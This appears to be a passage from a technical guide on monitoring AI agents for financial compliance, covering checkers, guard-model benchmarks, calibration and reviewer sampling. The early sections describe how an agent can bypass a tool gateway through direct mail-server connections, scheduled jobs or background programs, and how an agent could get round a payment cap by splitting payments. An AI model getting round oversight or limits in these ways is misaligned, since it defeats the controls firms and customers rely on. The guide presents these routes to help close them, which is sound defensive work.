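All these tests involved programming and computer commands, where the model often has to infer the duty from the task. Many of the broker's duties are already written down, so ordinary code can track them. When the agent first uses a mutual fund email, the software can open an entry for the FINRA filing with its deadline, and close it only when it receives proof of the filing. The checker also needs to run when the agent reports that it has finished, to look for duties the code doesn't track.

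### Actions that never reach the checker

A checker can't block an action it never receives. If the broker puts a gate in front of the agent's email tool, an agent that can run code could still write a short program that connects to the mail server directly, or schedule one to run overnight. The gate would have no record of messages sent either way.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) identifies 15 paths by which an agent's actions can take effect and eight system designs for controlling them. The table shows three of the designs and the number of paths each should always check.

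| Position of the check | Paths checked | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| A basic gateway between the agent and its online tools | 1 of 15 | The full request |
| The permission system in the agent's own software | 5 of 15 | The tool, the values and the session |
| The kernel, the core of the operating system | 13 of 15 | Files and network addresses, but not the tool or session |

An agent can bypass every design that doesn't reach the kernel by five paths, including scheduled jobs and programs left running in the background. Combining a gateway with the agent's own permission system doesn't block these paths. Monitoring at the kernel captures more actions but less of what they mean. For example, it might record that the agent contacted the mail server without showing that the email promised 8%.

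These counts come mostly from analysis of the designs. The team's test runs covered only four of the 15 paths, though the results agreed with the analysis. In the kernel test, an actual product missed eight of 15 actions, including every tool call, because it didn't monitor every place the kernel allows. "Checked" means only that the action reached the control, where the decision could still be wrong.

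The broker doesn't have to monitor paths that it can close. In the tests, blocking direct network connections stopped the agent from using them to bypass the gateway. The broker can also keep the passwords for its email and payment systems in the gateway, so that a program the agent writes doesn't have the passwords it needs to log in.

### Correcting, blocking and alerting a person

When the checker finds a problem, it can block the action or tell the agent what to fix. The guard in *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines each tool call before it runs and returns "pass", "block" or "provide corrective feedback". If a call lacks a customer number, for example, the agent receives a message naming the missing value and can try again, up to a limit that the builder sets. If the agent uses up its retries without fixing the problem, the guard blocks the call permanently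 and alerts a person, who receives the full history and all the feedback.

Naik and colleagues tested agents on 580 scenarios in areas such as email, finance and customer service. The best agent reached 74.8% overall accuracy, which required both a correct answer and the correct sequence of tool calls. Leaving out a required call accounted for 52–57% of the stronger models' failures. The guard's three checks cover omitted calls, invalid values in each call, and redundant or irrelevant calls.

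The guard recovered 19.9% of failures with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It scored 2.8 to 7.7 points higher than a defence that only added safety instructions to the agent's prompt. This is a useful gain with little disruption, but about four in five failures remained. The benchmark measures whether agents use their tools correctly, which is broader than compliance with regulations. Most of the team works for Vectara, which makes one of the three agent platforms in the study.

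For the broker, the retry loop works well for mistakes that the agent can legitimately correct, such as a missing customer number, but less well for prohibitions. An agent that is told it has reached the $10,000 cap for one recipient may send the rest of the money through another, and that payment would pass because the cap applies to each recipient separately. No one would be told about the first attempt, because the guard alerts a person only when the retries run out. The software should therefore block a prohibited payment and alert a reviewer at the first attempt.

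The builder also has to decide what happens if the reviewer doesn't answer. A suspicious payment should stay blocked, since sending it late usually does less harm than sending it wrongly. But leaving the FINRA filing blocked past its deadline will cause a violation, so the software should pass the alert to someone else well before then.

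## Naming the rule that was broken

When a reviewer receives a held email or blocked payment, the flag can be right or wrong about three separate things: whether the item breaks any rule, which rule it breaks, and whether the cited rule led to the verdict.

Suppose the checker correctly flags the email promising 8% a year for breaking Rule 2210 but cites the wrong paragraph. It cites (d)(5), which covers performance figures for mutual funds' past returns, and the email doesn't give any. A principal who looks up that paragraph finds no breach of it. She then has to search the rest of the rule herself, or she dismisses the flag and the promise goes out to customers.

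A checker can also cite the right paragraph without applying it, by flagging text because it mentions future profits and then picking the paragraph that fits best. A reviewer sees nothing wrong with such a flag until the rule changes. After February 2027, this checker would still cite paragraph (F) against projections that the new exception allows.

### Scoring a set of rules

This example omits paragraph (A), which overlaps with the others, to keep the arithmetic simple. That leaves three paragraphs of Rule 2210(d)(1) that the email breaks: (B) on promises, (D) on balancing benefits with risks, and (F) on projections. The checker reports (B), (F) and (d)(5), so it names two of the three and adds a wrong one.

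- **Exact match** is the share of items for which the reported set is identical to the true set. This email counts as a failure.
- **Rule precision** is the share of reported rules that the item really breaks, here two of three, or 67%.
- **Rule recall** is the share of broken rules that the checker reports, also two of three, or 67%.

A test that asked only whether the checker had spotted a violation would count the email as a complete success.

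Evaluators usually pool the rules from all items before they calculate precision and recall, so an email that breaks six rules counts for more than an email that breaks one. If an email breaks no rules, an agent that names none scores an exact match. Overlapping rules can distort precision, recall and exact match. If the experts had kept paragraph (A) in the answer, the same flag would have had a recall of 50%, although it would have been just as useful to the principal.

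Feng and colleagues, who built the guard model AdaGuard, published enough figures to distinguish detecting a violation from naming the rules broken. Their test set, AdaptiveSafety, has 1,000 records of user requests and agents' actions, half of which contain a rule violation. The counts below are calculated from their percentages, with unusable answers counted as errors.

| | AdaGuard-8B | GPT-5.2 |
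|---|---|---|
| Violations spotted, out of 500 | 411 | 469 |
| Violations with exactly the right rule set | 287 | 235 |
| Errors on compliant items, out of 500 | 16 | 208 |
| Rule precision | 85.0% | 44.2% |
| Rule recall | 65.6% | 78.2% |

GPT-5.2 spotted more violations but gave the exact rule set for only half of them, and more than half of the rules it named were wrong. AdaGuard had the advantage of training on data from the same source. On DynaBench, the test set made for DynaGuard, GPT-5.2 led by 82.9% to 70.7% on exact match. The figures imply that each violating conversation in DynaBench breaks a single rule, which makes an exact match much easier.

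### SafePyramid's three levels

The only task in *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is to identify all the rules that a conversation breaks. The researchers used language models to write 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots in ten areas, including privacy, fraud and specialised advice. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty.

At the first level, a model can judge each rule separately. Some rules are distractors, which relate to the topic of the conversation but aren't broken in it. The second level adds exceptions, which can excuse a breach, and conditional rules, which can turn acceptable behaviour into a breach. In one example, a user mentions research and location data, which triggers a requirement for written consent that the chatbot then fails to meet. The third level rewrites the policy in invented concepts and terms, so a model can't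 rely on what it already knows about safety rules.

| Level | Rules per policy | Rules broken | Exact match, GPT-5.5 | Exact match, Claude Opus 4.7 | Exact match, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rules | 16.1 | 5.5 | 54.0% | 58.1% | 38.6% |
| Rules that depend on each other | 28.7 | 6.3 | 35.3% | 30.4% | 2.0% |
| Unfamiliar policies | 33.0 | 6.8 | 12.9% | 13.7% | 0.2% |

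Exact match falls quickly as the number of rules grows, even if a model's accuracy on each rule stays the same. The published averages imply that GPT-5.5 misjudged roughly 4% of individual rules at both of the first two levels. Much of its drop in exact match from 54.0% to 35.3% may therefore come from having to judge 29 rules correctly instead of 16. At the third level it misjudged between 6% and 9%, so the individual rules in the unfamiliar policies were harder to judge.

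The guard model's score collapsed at the second level for a different reason. When Zhang and colleagues gave it one rule at a time, with the related rules already arranged, its exact match rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. GPT-5.5 also improved, from 35.3% to 51.5%, but did slightly worse than before at the other two levels. This further supports checking the broker's criteria one at a time, with their exceptions attached.

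The errors also changed with the level. At the first level, models often matched words without checking who said them or whether the speaker was denying them, which can lead a checker to flag "Nobody can promise 8% a year". At the second level, they applied exceptions too readily because one phrase resembled the exception's condition and they overlooked context that ruled out the exception. At the third level, GPT-5.5 sometimes listed a conditional rule as broken when it should have used that rule to decide whether another was broken.

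These scores exclude conversations that the model refused to judge, which made up 7.9% of the total for GPT-5.5. The team has no human scores for comparison. Domain experts agreed with over 90% of the answer-key labels they reviewed, but a single wrong label prevents a model that judges every rule correctly from getting an exact match, so the highest achievable score may be well below 100%.

### Verdicts that survive the loss of the rule

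Even an exact match doesn't prove that the checker applied the rules it named. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, researchers at Lexsi Labs tested this by changing the rule while keeping the case the same. They used five open models and cases from OmniCompliance-100K, a dataset whose labels come from regulatory enforcement texts. They drew 200 cases from each of 20 areas, except one that had only 146. The areas included the GDPR, US health privacy, money laundering and online platform policies.

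Each model read a rule and a case and answered "compliant" or "non-compliant". The researchers then asked again after deleting the rule, swapping it for a rule from another area, or negating it by changing "must" and "shall" to "must not" and "shall not". They negated only rules that contained "must" or "shall".

| Model | Same verdict, rule deleted | Same verdict, rule swapped | Same verdict, rule negated | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it |
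|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.8% | 88.2% | 86.5% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.6% | 92.1% | 94.0% | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.9% | 90.5% | 91.6% | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 92.4% | 89.7% | 93.5% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 98.6% | 98.5% | 99.1% | 51.1% | 50.0% |

Across all five models, the verdict stayed the same in 94.7% of cases when the rule was deleted, 91.8% when it was swapped and 93.0% when it was negated. Two of the models were slightly more accurate without the rule. Llama Guard, a harm filter, returned "compliant" almost every time. The rule had to go where its list of categories normally goes, so its result is weak evidence about guard models designed to read a policy.

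The result reflects less badly on the four general models than it first appears to, because many of the case descriptions made the answer obvious. A hospital losing patient files sounds like a violation whatever rule accompanies the description. The prompt also included only the first 300 characters of each rule, which could cut off the relevant part. It allowed only two answers, so a model could not reply "cannot tell" when the rule was missing.

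The researchers tried to isolate cases in which the rule mattered by selecting those that a model judged correctly with the rule and incorrectly without it. This gave 94 to 187 cases for each general model, out of about 3,900. Swapping the rule changed 73–78% of the verdicts on these cases. But this selection favours cases in which the model changes its answer easily. If the verdicts before and after the swap had been unrelated, 67–72% would still have changed, and only Llama-3.1-8B clearly exceeded the rate calculated for it this way.

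No model became significantly more accurate when the prompt gave the full rule and told the model to copy out the most relevant clause before answering. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points on the cases where changing the rule had made no difference. Adjusting the internal activations of two Llama models brought no significant gain either.

The researchers propose an audit, Output Compliance Sensitivity, that measures the share of verdicts that change under the three edits. The share ranged from 1.3% for Llama Guard to 9.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. The audit needs neither expert labels nor access to the model's internals, so a buyer can run it on a vendor's product before deployment. The buyer should use cases like its own, because the score varies with the material. Llama-3.3-70B scored 8.1% on the enforcement cases but 31.8% on a set of contract questions. A low score is a reason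 to investigate further, since the audit doesn't establish which verdicts should have changed.

### Citing a clause without applying it

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) designed a second test, described in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, in which the correct verdict is always known. Each of its 200 sets combines two rules with two cases. For example, one rule might require a firm to delete personal data within 90 days and the other to keep it for at least 90 days, while one firm keeps it for 30 days and another for 400. Each rule and each case appears in one violating pair and one compliant pair, so the verdict can't be determined from either alone.

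Random guessing would get all four verdicts in a set right 6.25% of the time. LPG, the guard model that reasons in "latent tokens", scored 1.0%. A small general model scored zero when it had to answer immediately, but 74.4% when it could reason step by step. Sadhu and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning on only 40 sets, so the true figure could be from 59% to 85%. They conclude that the task is solvable, but don't claim that written reasoning is the only way to solve it.

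In another test, they gave LPG a list of rules and replaced the broken one with a version that permitted the same behaviour. LPG identified the position of the relevant clause 91–95% of the time but changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases. A reviewer could therefore open the cited clause and find that it allows what the checker flagged. LPG's developers had reported a milder form of the problem in two other guard models, which switched to "safe" only 64% and 36% of the time when the broken rule was removed from the policy.

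Sadhu and colleagues also found that accuracy on public benchmarks is poor evidence that a model uses the rules. A simple word-counting program given only the case, not the rules, scored 0.93 on OmniCompliance, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such programs also scored above 0.9 on SafePyramid and DynaBench. These scores are for yes-or-no verdicts, so they don't show that word counts could reproduce SafePyramid's full rule sets.

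### Training on changed rules

A model that always sees the same behaviour with the same label can learn to ignore the policy. Feng and colleagues therefore trained AdaGuard on sets of related examples, 10,939 in all. In some, the record of what the agent did stays the same while a permission, threshold or exception in the policy changes. In others, the policy stays the same while the record changes, for instance from carrying out a request to refusing it. A $9,000 payment, for example, would comply with a $10,000 limit but break a $5,000 limit, while a $4,000 payment would comply with both. The team also reordered and renumbered rules, added relevant rules that the agent hadn't broken, and updated the answers to match.

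The training rewarded complete rule sets. An exact answer earned 1 point, and naming no rules for an item that broke one earned −0.5. The flag on the broker's email, with two right rules and one wrong one, would have earned about 0.33.

AdaGuard-8B judged 89.5% of the AdaptiveSafety test items correctly and matched the full rule set in 77.1%. Its exact-match rate was about the same, 77.2%, for policies with 51–100 rules. Feng and colleagues don't report how often AdaGuard got both members of a changed pair right, which would be direct evidence that it follows the policy. Each result comes from a single run.

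Ant Group's SingGuard, a guard model for text and images, had similar training. In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) widened and narrowed rules, added exemptions, and worked out the correct label again after each edit. Unlike Feng and colleagues, they report separate results for policy shifts, on 500 items of each of four kinds. The table compares SingGuard in its slow mode, which checks the rules one by one, with a general model.

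| Label under the usual policy | Policy supplied in the test | Right verdict | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | A new rule covers the item | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe | No rule covers the item | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe | No rule covers the item | Safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Safe | A new rule covers the item | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Average | | | 64.7% | 74.2% |

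The training made SingGuard much better at enforcing new rules, although it still missed 43% of the items that only a new rule prohibited. The training did not make it better at dropping old rules, and in 28% of cases it still flagged items that the policy no longer covered. Ant Group built both SingGuard and the benchmark. A larger general model, Qwen3-32B-Thinking, averaged 70.9% on the same test.

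### A rule-swap test for buyers

A buyer can run a similar test on any checker that accepts a written policy. The test needs items that experts have already judged, including compliant ones, and an instruction to the checker to apply only the rules supplied. The table shows how the checker should assess the 8% email when the policy contains the three paragraphs the email breaks and several it complies with.

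| Change to the policy | Right verdict | Rules the checker should cite |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the email run twice | Possible violation both times | (B), (D), (F) |
| Delete (F) | Possible violation | (B), (D) |
| Delete (B), (D) and (F) | Compliant | None |
| Delete every rule | Cannot tell | None |
| Swap (B), (D) and (F) for rules on patient records | Compliant | None |
| Put the rules in a different order | Possible violation | (B), (D), (F) |
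| Give the rules new numbers | Possible violation | The same three, under their new numbers |

The first row measures how much the answers vary by chance. The second shows why the buyer must compare the cited rules as well as the verdicts. Deleting (F) shouldn't clear the email, which still breaks two other paragraphs, so a buyer who compared only the verdicts would wrongly conclude that the checker was insensitive to the change. Reordering is worth testing because it lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy by more than seven points.

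The buyer should then add crossed sets like those of Sadhu and colleagues. Invented internal policies work well because the checker can't have learned them in training.

| | "We target 8% a year" | "The fund returned 8% last year" |
|---|---|---|
| Emails may state past returns but not targets | Possible violation | Compliant |
| Emails may state targets but not past returns | Compliant | Possible violation |

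The checker is credited with a set only if all four verdicts are right. A checker that rejects any mention of 8% gets two of the four right, as does one that approves everything.

For the other changes, the buyer should report two figures: how often the answer changed correctly when it should have, and how often it stayed the same when it should have. A checker that flags everything does well on the second figure and badly on the first. If a checker fails, the buyer can give it one rule at a time or let it reason before answering, and then repeat the test. Some products don't let the buyer edit the rules, so the buyer can't run the test on them. Reviewers using those products should treat the rule in a flag as a suggestion of where to look first.

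## Setting the accuracy a check must reach, and proving it

A checker can apply the right rules and still make too many mistakes to be useful. The acceptable error rate depends on how often the generator breaks a rule, how much harm a missed violation does, what a review costs, and whether a person also reads the outputs that pass.

Regulators don't specify how accurate a check must be. FINRA expects a broker's procedures to cover a model's accuracy but sets no minimum. In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing model risk. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, one of those regulators, the new guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI and sets no enforceable standards. A broker therefore has to choose its own target and be able to defend it.

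### Ten thousand messages a day

Suppose a large broker's generator writes 10,000 messages a day and 1% of them break a rule. The checker catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the compliant messages.

| | Breaks a rule | Breaks no rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Checker passes it | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 messages flagged, 90 are real violations, a precision of about 15%, so a reviewer opens six or seven flags for every real violation. Yet the checker gives the right verdict on 95% of messages. A program that passed every message would be right 99% of the time and catch no violations, so a vendor's claim of "95% accuracy" means very little here.

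Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% would reduce false flags from 495 to about 50 and raise precision to about 65%, but the checker would still miss ten violations a day.

For a base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the formula is:

precision = *b* × *r* ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The next table keeps recall at 90% and varies the base rate.

| Base rate | Precision with a 5% false-positive rate | Precision with a 0.5% false-positive rate |
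|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 15% |
| 1% | 15% | 65% |
| 10% | 67% | 95% |
| 40% | 92% | 99% |

If 40% of the messages in a vendor's test set are violations, the vendor can honestly report 92% precision for a checker that would manage 15% on the broker's messages. Improving the generator also lowers the checker's precision. If only one message in a thousand broke a rule, far fewer violations would reach customers, but 98% of the flags would be false alarms.

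To estimate its base rate, the broker can subtract the false-positive rate from the share of messages flagged, then divide by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate. Here that gives (5.85% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 1%. A small error in the false-positive rate changes the estimate a lot. If the true rate were 4.5%, the base rate would be about 1.6%. Reading a random sample of messages is a useful cross-check.

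### When a flag is worth a review

Many checkers can give a probability *p* that a message breaks a rule, and the builder has to decide how high *p* must be to trigger a flag. Let *C* be the cost of a review, *H* the harm of a violation that reaches customers, and *s* the chance that the reviewer catches a violation in a flagged message.

Passing the message costs *p* × *H* on average. Flagging it costs *C* for the review, plus *p* × (1 − *s*) × *H* for the violations that the reviewer overlooks. Flagging is cheaper when:

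*p* > *C* ÷ (*H* × *s*)

If a review costs $10, a violation does $1,000 of harm and the reviewer catches 80% of violations, the threshold for reviewing a message is a violation probability of 10 ÷ (1,000 × 0.8), or 1.25%. Reviewing a message with a 2% probability of violation saves $16 on average, which is more than the review costs, but at 1% it saves only $8.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a general rule for such decisions that includes the formula above as a special case. He also warns against inconsistent cost tables. The table for a well-known bank loan dataset set the cost of refusing a good customer at 1 and a bad one at 0, although refusing either has the same effect on the bank's cash. The broker would make a similar mistake by counting the $10 only for false alarms, since the reviewer spends the same time on a correct flag.

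The harm can also differ between messages. Elkan gives the example of a large credit card payment, which a bank may sensibly refuse even if it is probably legitimate. If a misleading email to thousands of customers would do $50,000 of harm, the threshold for that email falls to 0.025%. For a note to one customer that could do $100 of harm, it rises to 12.5%.

Applied to the 10,000 messages, the same costs allow a comparison of four arrangements.

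| Arrangement | Cost of reviews | Violations that reach customers | Total daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | 100 | $100,000 |
| A person reads everything | $100,000 | 20 | $120,000 |
| Checker with a 5% false-positive rate | $5,850 | 28 | $33,850 |
| Checker with a 0.5% false-positive rate | $1,400 | 28 | $29,400 |

The checker is well worth having even at 15% precision. Human review of every message costs more than doing nothing, because the average message's 1% chance of breaking a rule is below the threshold. For the checker with the 5% false-positive rate, raising recall from 90% to 95% would save about as much as cutting false alarms by 90%. If a violation did only $100 of harm, cutting false alarms would save more than ten times as much as raising recall.

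Even if the check had perfect recall, the reviewer would overlook a fifth of the violations, leaving 20 a day. A broker that can tolerate only five a day must also improve its reviewers or its generator.

The calculation changes if a person also reads the emails that pass, as a principal must with retail communications. Suppose she would catch 50% of violations in unflagged emails and 80% in flagged ones. A flag then raises her chance of catching a violation by only 30 percentage points, so if it still took $10 of extra time, the threshold would be 10 ÷ (1,000 × 0.3), or 3.3%. But the extra time should be shorter, because she would read the email anyway. If it cost $2, the threshold would be 0.67%.

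These figures are rough, and *s* may fall if reviewers see too many false alarms. The formula is only for deciding where to spend reviewers' time. The broker still can't send an email it knows breaks Rule 2210, even if the expected fine is small.

### Calibrated probabilities

The threshold is useful only if the checker's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the messages it scores at 2% break a rule. Suppose it gives a probability of 1% to messages that break a rule 10% of the time. The software would pass them all, although reviewing each one would cost $10 and save $80 on average.

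Language models have tended to be overconfident. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) measures the average gap between a guard model's confidence and its accuracy. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points even for the two better-performing models, and it varied widely between datasets. Llama Guard and two other models gave most of their answers with 90–100% confidence. Newer models may be better calibrated, but a threshold near 1% leaves little room for error, so the builder has to measure calibration.

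The usual method is to sort expert-labelled messages by score and count the violations at each level. The scores can be useful even if they are wrong as probabilities. Elkan notes that one common type of classifier gives extreme probabilities but tends to rank cases correctly, and he recommends finding its threshold by experiment. Estimating the violation rate at each level takes a lot of data. If ten of 800 messages with similar scores break a rule, the best estimate of the rate is 1.25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 2.3%.

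A change in the base rate also changes the right probability. Builders often calibrate on a set that is half violations, because violations are rare in live traffic. Elkan's correction is easiest to apply to odds, which are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*):

live odds = test odds × (live base-rate odds ÷ test base-rate odds)

A score of 50% on the half-and-half set corresponds to 1% in live traffic, and the broker's threshold of 1.25% corresponds to a score of about 56%. A builder who applied the 1.25% threshold to the uncorrected scores would flag far too many messages.

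The correction assumes that only the mix has changed and that live violations still look like the ones in the test set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same problem with test results, which arises because expert labels are expensive, so teams collect them in advance and keep using them while live traffic changes. Recall and the false-positive rate can still hold on live traffic if the judge behaves the same way on each kind of item, but precision can't, because it depends on the base rate.

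### How many known violations a test needs

Suppose the checker catches every violation in a test. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all *n* violations is (1 − *m*)^*n*. The largest miss rate that still gives a 5% chance of such a clean result is:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a checker misses none of n known violations, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the "rule of three". To show that a checker misses at most 1% of violations, a tester therefore needs about 300 known violations and no misses. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact version for medical trials and repeats an older warning that zero false negatives in a small sample can make people unreasonably optimistic.

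If the checker misses some violations, the test has to be larger. This table shows how many known violations the tester needs for the same 95% confidence.

| Misses in the test | To show a miss rate of at most 10% | At most 5% | At most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The checker missed one of the four violations in the ten-email test set, which is consistent with a true miss rate as high as 75%.

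The tester needs these numbers for each rule. If a test contains 240 promises and 60 emails that leave out the risks, and the checker catches all 300, its overall miss rate on that mixture is at most about 1%, but the bound for omissions alone is 5%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same approach in drug safety research, applying the rule of three separately to patients grouped by age and gender. Showing a miss rate of at most 1% on each of the broker's six criteria would take about 1,800 known violations.

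Finding violations in live traffic is slow. At a base rate of 1%, someone would have to read about 30,000 random messages to find 300 violations of any kind. If a tenth of those violations broke a particular rule, finding 300 violations of that rule would take about 300,000 messages. The broker can use drafts that principals rejected in the past, or ask experts to add violations to compliant emails. The examples must differ in substance, because 300 rewordings of one promise are closer to one test than to 300. Invented violations may also be easier to spot than real ones, so the tester should report results for them separately.

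Compliant emails are easier to find, but measuring the false-positive rate also takes a large sample. If the checker flags five of 1,000 compliant emails, its false-positive rate is 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 1.2%. With 90% recall and a 1% base rate, precision could be anywhere from 44% to 85%.

### Reading a sample of what passed

Once the checker is in use, a reviewer can read a random sample of the messages it passes. The rule of three also applies here, but it gives an upper bound on the share of passed messages that break a rule, which differs from the miss rate.

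In the example, the checker passes 9,415 messages a day. If a reviewer reads 300 of them and finds no violations, at most about 1% of passed messages break a rule. The checker could therefore miss up to 94 violations a day while catching 90, so its recall could be as low as 49%. Showing that at most 0.1% of passed messages break a rule takes a sample of 3,000 messages with no violations. A reviewer could read that many in a month at 100 a day, if nothing else changed in that time.

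*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a real company whose chatbot gave regulated financial advice, delivering 12,000 responses a day without prior review. Staff sampled 50 of them, or 0.4%. Paul and Nandy's software checks AI systems against criteria drawn from the EU AI Act. For one criterion, it calculates the sample needed to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence, and it reported that 0.4% was far too low.

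Paul and Nandy don't give the required rate, which depends on what "5% deviation" means. If it means that 5% of responses are bad, 59 clean responses would rule that out, while 50 would put the upper bound at 5.8%, or about 700 bad responses a day. If it means measuring a quality score such as "80% of answers are good" to within five percentage points, the team needs about 250 responses, or 2% of the daily total.

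In both cases the number of responses sampled matters much more than the percentage. A sample of 50 from 1,200 responses would be ten times the share but give almost the same bound. Sampling for longer also helps, since 50 a day adds up to 350 in a week, and 350 clean responses would bring the bound below 1%. A week's sample may be enough to detect a slow decline, but it would come too late for customers who received bad advice earlier in the week.

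### Letting the checker decide only when it is confident

A checker that is unreliable overall may be reliable on the items it finds easy. In selective evaluation, the software accepts a model's verdict only when its confidence is high enough, and sends the rest to a stronger model or a person. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to choose the cut-off so that the accepted verdicts agree with human judgment at a chosen rate. It works as follows:

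1. People label a calibration set, usually 500 items in their experiments.
2. The model judges each item and gives a confidence.
3. Starting with the strictest cut-off, the software counts the disagreements among the items above it and calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate.
4. It lowers the cut-off step by step and keeps the last one before the bound exceeds the limit.

For a disagreement limit α and a permitted chance of failure δ, the resulting cut-off satisfies:

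P(model agrees with people | model decides) ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ. Jung and colleagues set δ at 10%, so about one calibration set in ten may give a cut-off that is too lenient.

In one test, the method predicted which of two summaries people preferred, using three models in sequence from cheapest to most expensive. With a target of 90% agreement, it decided 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials. Trusting GPT-4 whenever it reported at least 90% confidence decided 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42.0% of trials.

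The method works without calibrated probabilities, but a better confidence measure lets the software decide more cases. Jung and colleagues built one by showing the model a few past decisions by each of five human annotators, asking it to predict each annotator's answer, and averaging the results. This halved GPT-4's calibration error.

A later paper, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), describes a system in which a model that isn't confident in its judgement searches the web and judges again. If it still isn't confident, it leaves the item for a person. The broker's checker could look up the prospectus in the same way. The mathematical guarantee applies to a pair of cut-offs fixed in advance, but the main procedure picks the best of many pairs on the same data, so the paper also reports a stricter version that corrects for this selection.

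Both studies covered questions such as which answer people prefer or whether a factual answer is right, so a broker can't simply copy their guarantee. If 1% of messages break a rule, a model that confidently passes everything agrees with the experts 99% of the time, which meets a 95% agreement target while missing every violation. The broker should therefore set a separate limit on the share of known violations that the checker confidently passes. For a 1% limit, the broker again needs about 300 known violations per rule.

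The guarantee also fails if live items differ from the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested one such change by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others, and the method still met its target in more than 90% of trials. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports worse results for a related method that filters out doubtful factual claims. Its guarantee was not robust when the calibration claims came from a different source, and the versions that did seem robust were much less useful. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) lists changes that can cause such failures, including harder prompts, an unfamiliar family of models, and gradual drift as new models appear.

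A checker's overall agreement with experts can fall simply because the mix of messages changes. Suppose a checker agrees with experts on 97% of fund emails and 77% of insurance emails. If nine in ten emails are about funds, overall agreement is 95%. If the broker's insurance business grows until half the emails are about insurance, agreement falls to 87%, although the checker is no worse at either kind. *CS-WCP* (2026) develops a correction for cases where the new proportions are uncertain. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work that some methods give each group its own guarantee. These methods need enough labelled examples from every group.

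### When experts disagree

All these tests treat the experts' labels as correct. When violations are rare, even a few wrong labels can badly distort the results. Suppose a perfect checker judges the 10,000 messages, and the experts wrongly label 1% of the compliant ones as violations. That adds 99 false violations to the 100 real ones, and because the checker flags only the real ones, its measured recall is about 50%.

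A tester can't prove a 1% miss rate if experts often disagree about the labels, as the FinGuard experts initially did on about one exchange in eight. A second reading can fix careless labels, but it won't settle whether a borderline email is "misleading".

The broker can have two experts label each test item separately, without seeing the checker's verdict, and ask a third to settle any differences. The tester should then report results separately for items the first two experts agreed on and items they didn't. To judge the checker fairly, the tester should compare its rate of agreement with each expert across all items to the experts' rate of agreement with each other. If two principals agree on 85% of the emails, a checker that agrees with each of them on 84% is doing about as well as anyone can measure.

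Disputed items are also good candidates for a "cannot tell" verdict. In Jung and colleagues' study, an average of 90% of annotators chose the majority answer on items the software decided, compared with 82% on items it declined to decide. The software tended to leave the more contested cases to people, as a broker would want. A test that leaves out disputed items can't show whether a checker does this.

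### A trial run beside the reviewers

Before relying on the checker, the broker should run it on live messages while the reviewers work as usual without seeing its verdicts, so that their decisions remain an independent standard. Another expert should then judge the messages on which the checker and the reviewer disagree, without knowing which of them raised the concern.

The trial can also be used to estimate how many violations the checker and the reviewers both missed. Suppose the checker finds 90 real violations, the reviewers find 80, and 72 of these are the same. The reviewers found 80% of the checker's 90, so if the two make independent errors, the reviewers found about 80% of all violations. The estimated total is then 80 ÷ 0.8, or 100. Together they found 98, so both missed about two. If they tend to overlook the same subtle violations, they missed more than this estimate, and the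 expert should also read a sample of messages that both passed.

The trial should run until it has collected enough violations, rather than for a fixed period. A broker that sends 200 emails a day at a 1% base rate averages two violations a day and would need 150 working days to collect 300. Such a firm can use the trial mainly to measure the base rate and the false-positive rate on real messages, but it has to measure recall on a stored set of known violations.

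After the hidden trial, the broker can show reviewers the flags while they continue to read everything. If the results remain good, reviewers can read only a sample of the correspondence that passes. The broker can also keep measuring recall by adding known violations to the queue, provided the software makes them impossible to send.

People who didn't build the checker should test it. The new US bank guidance, which the Federal Reserve helped to write, recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts from a model's development through to monitoring in use. The guidance excludes generative AI, but a broker can apply the same principle.

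### Retesting after a change

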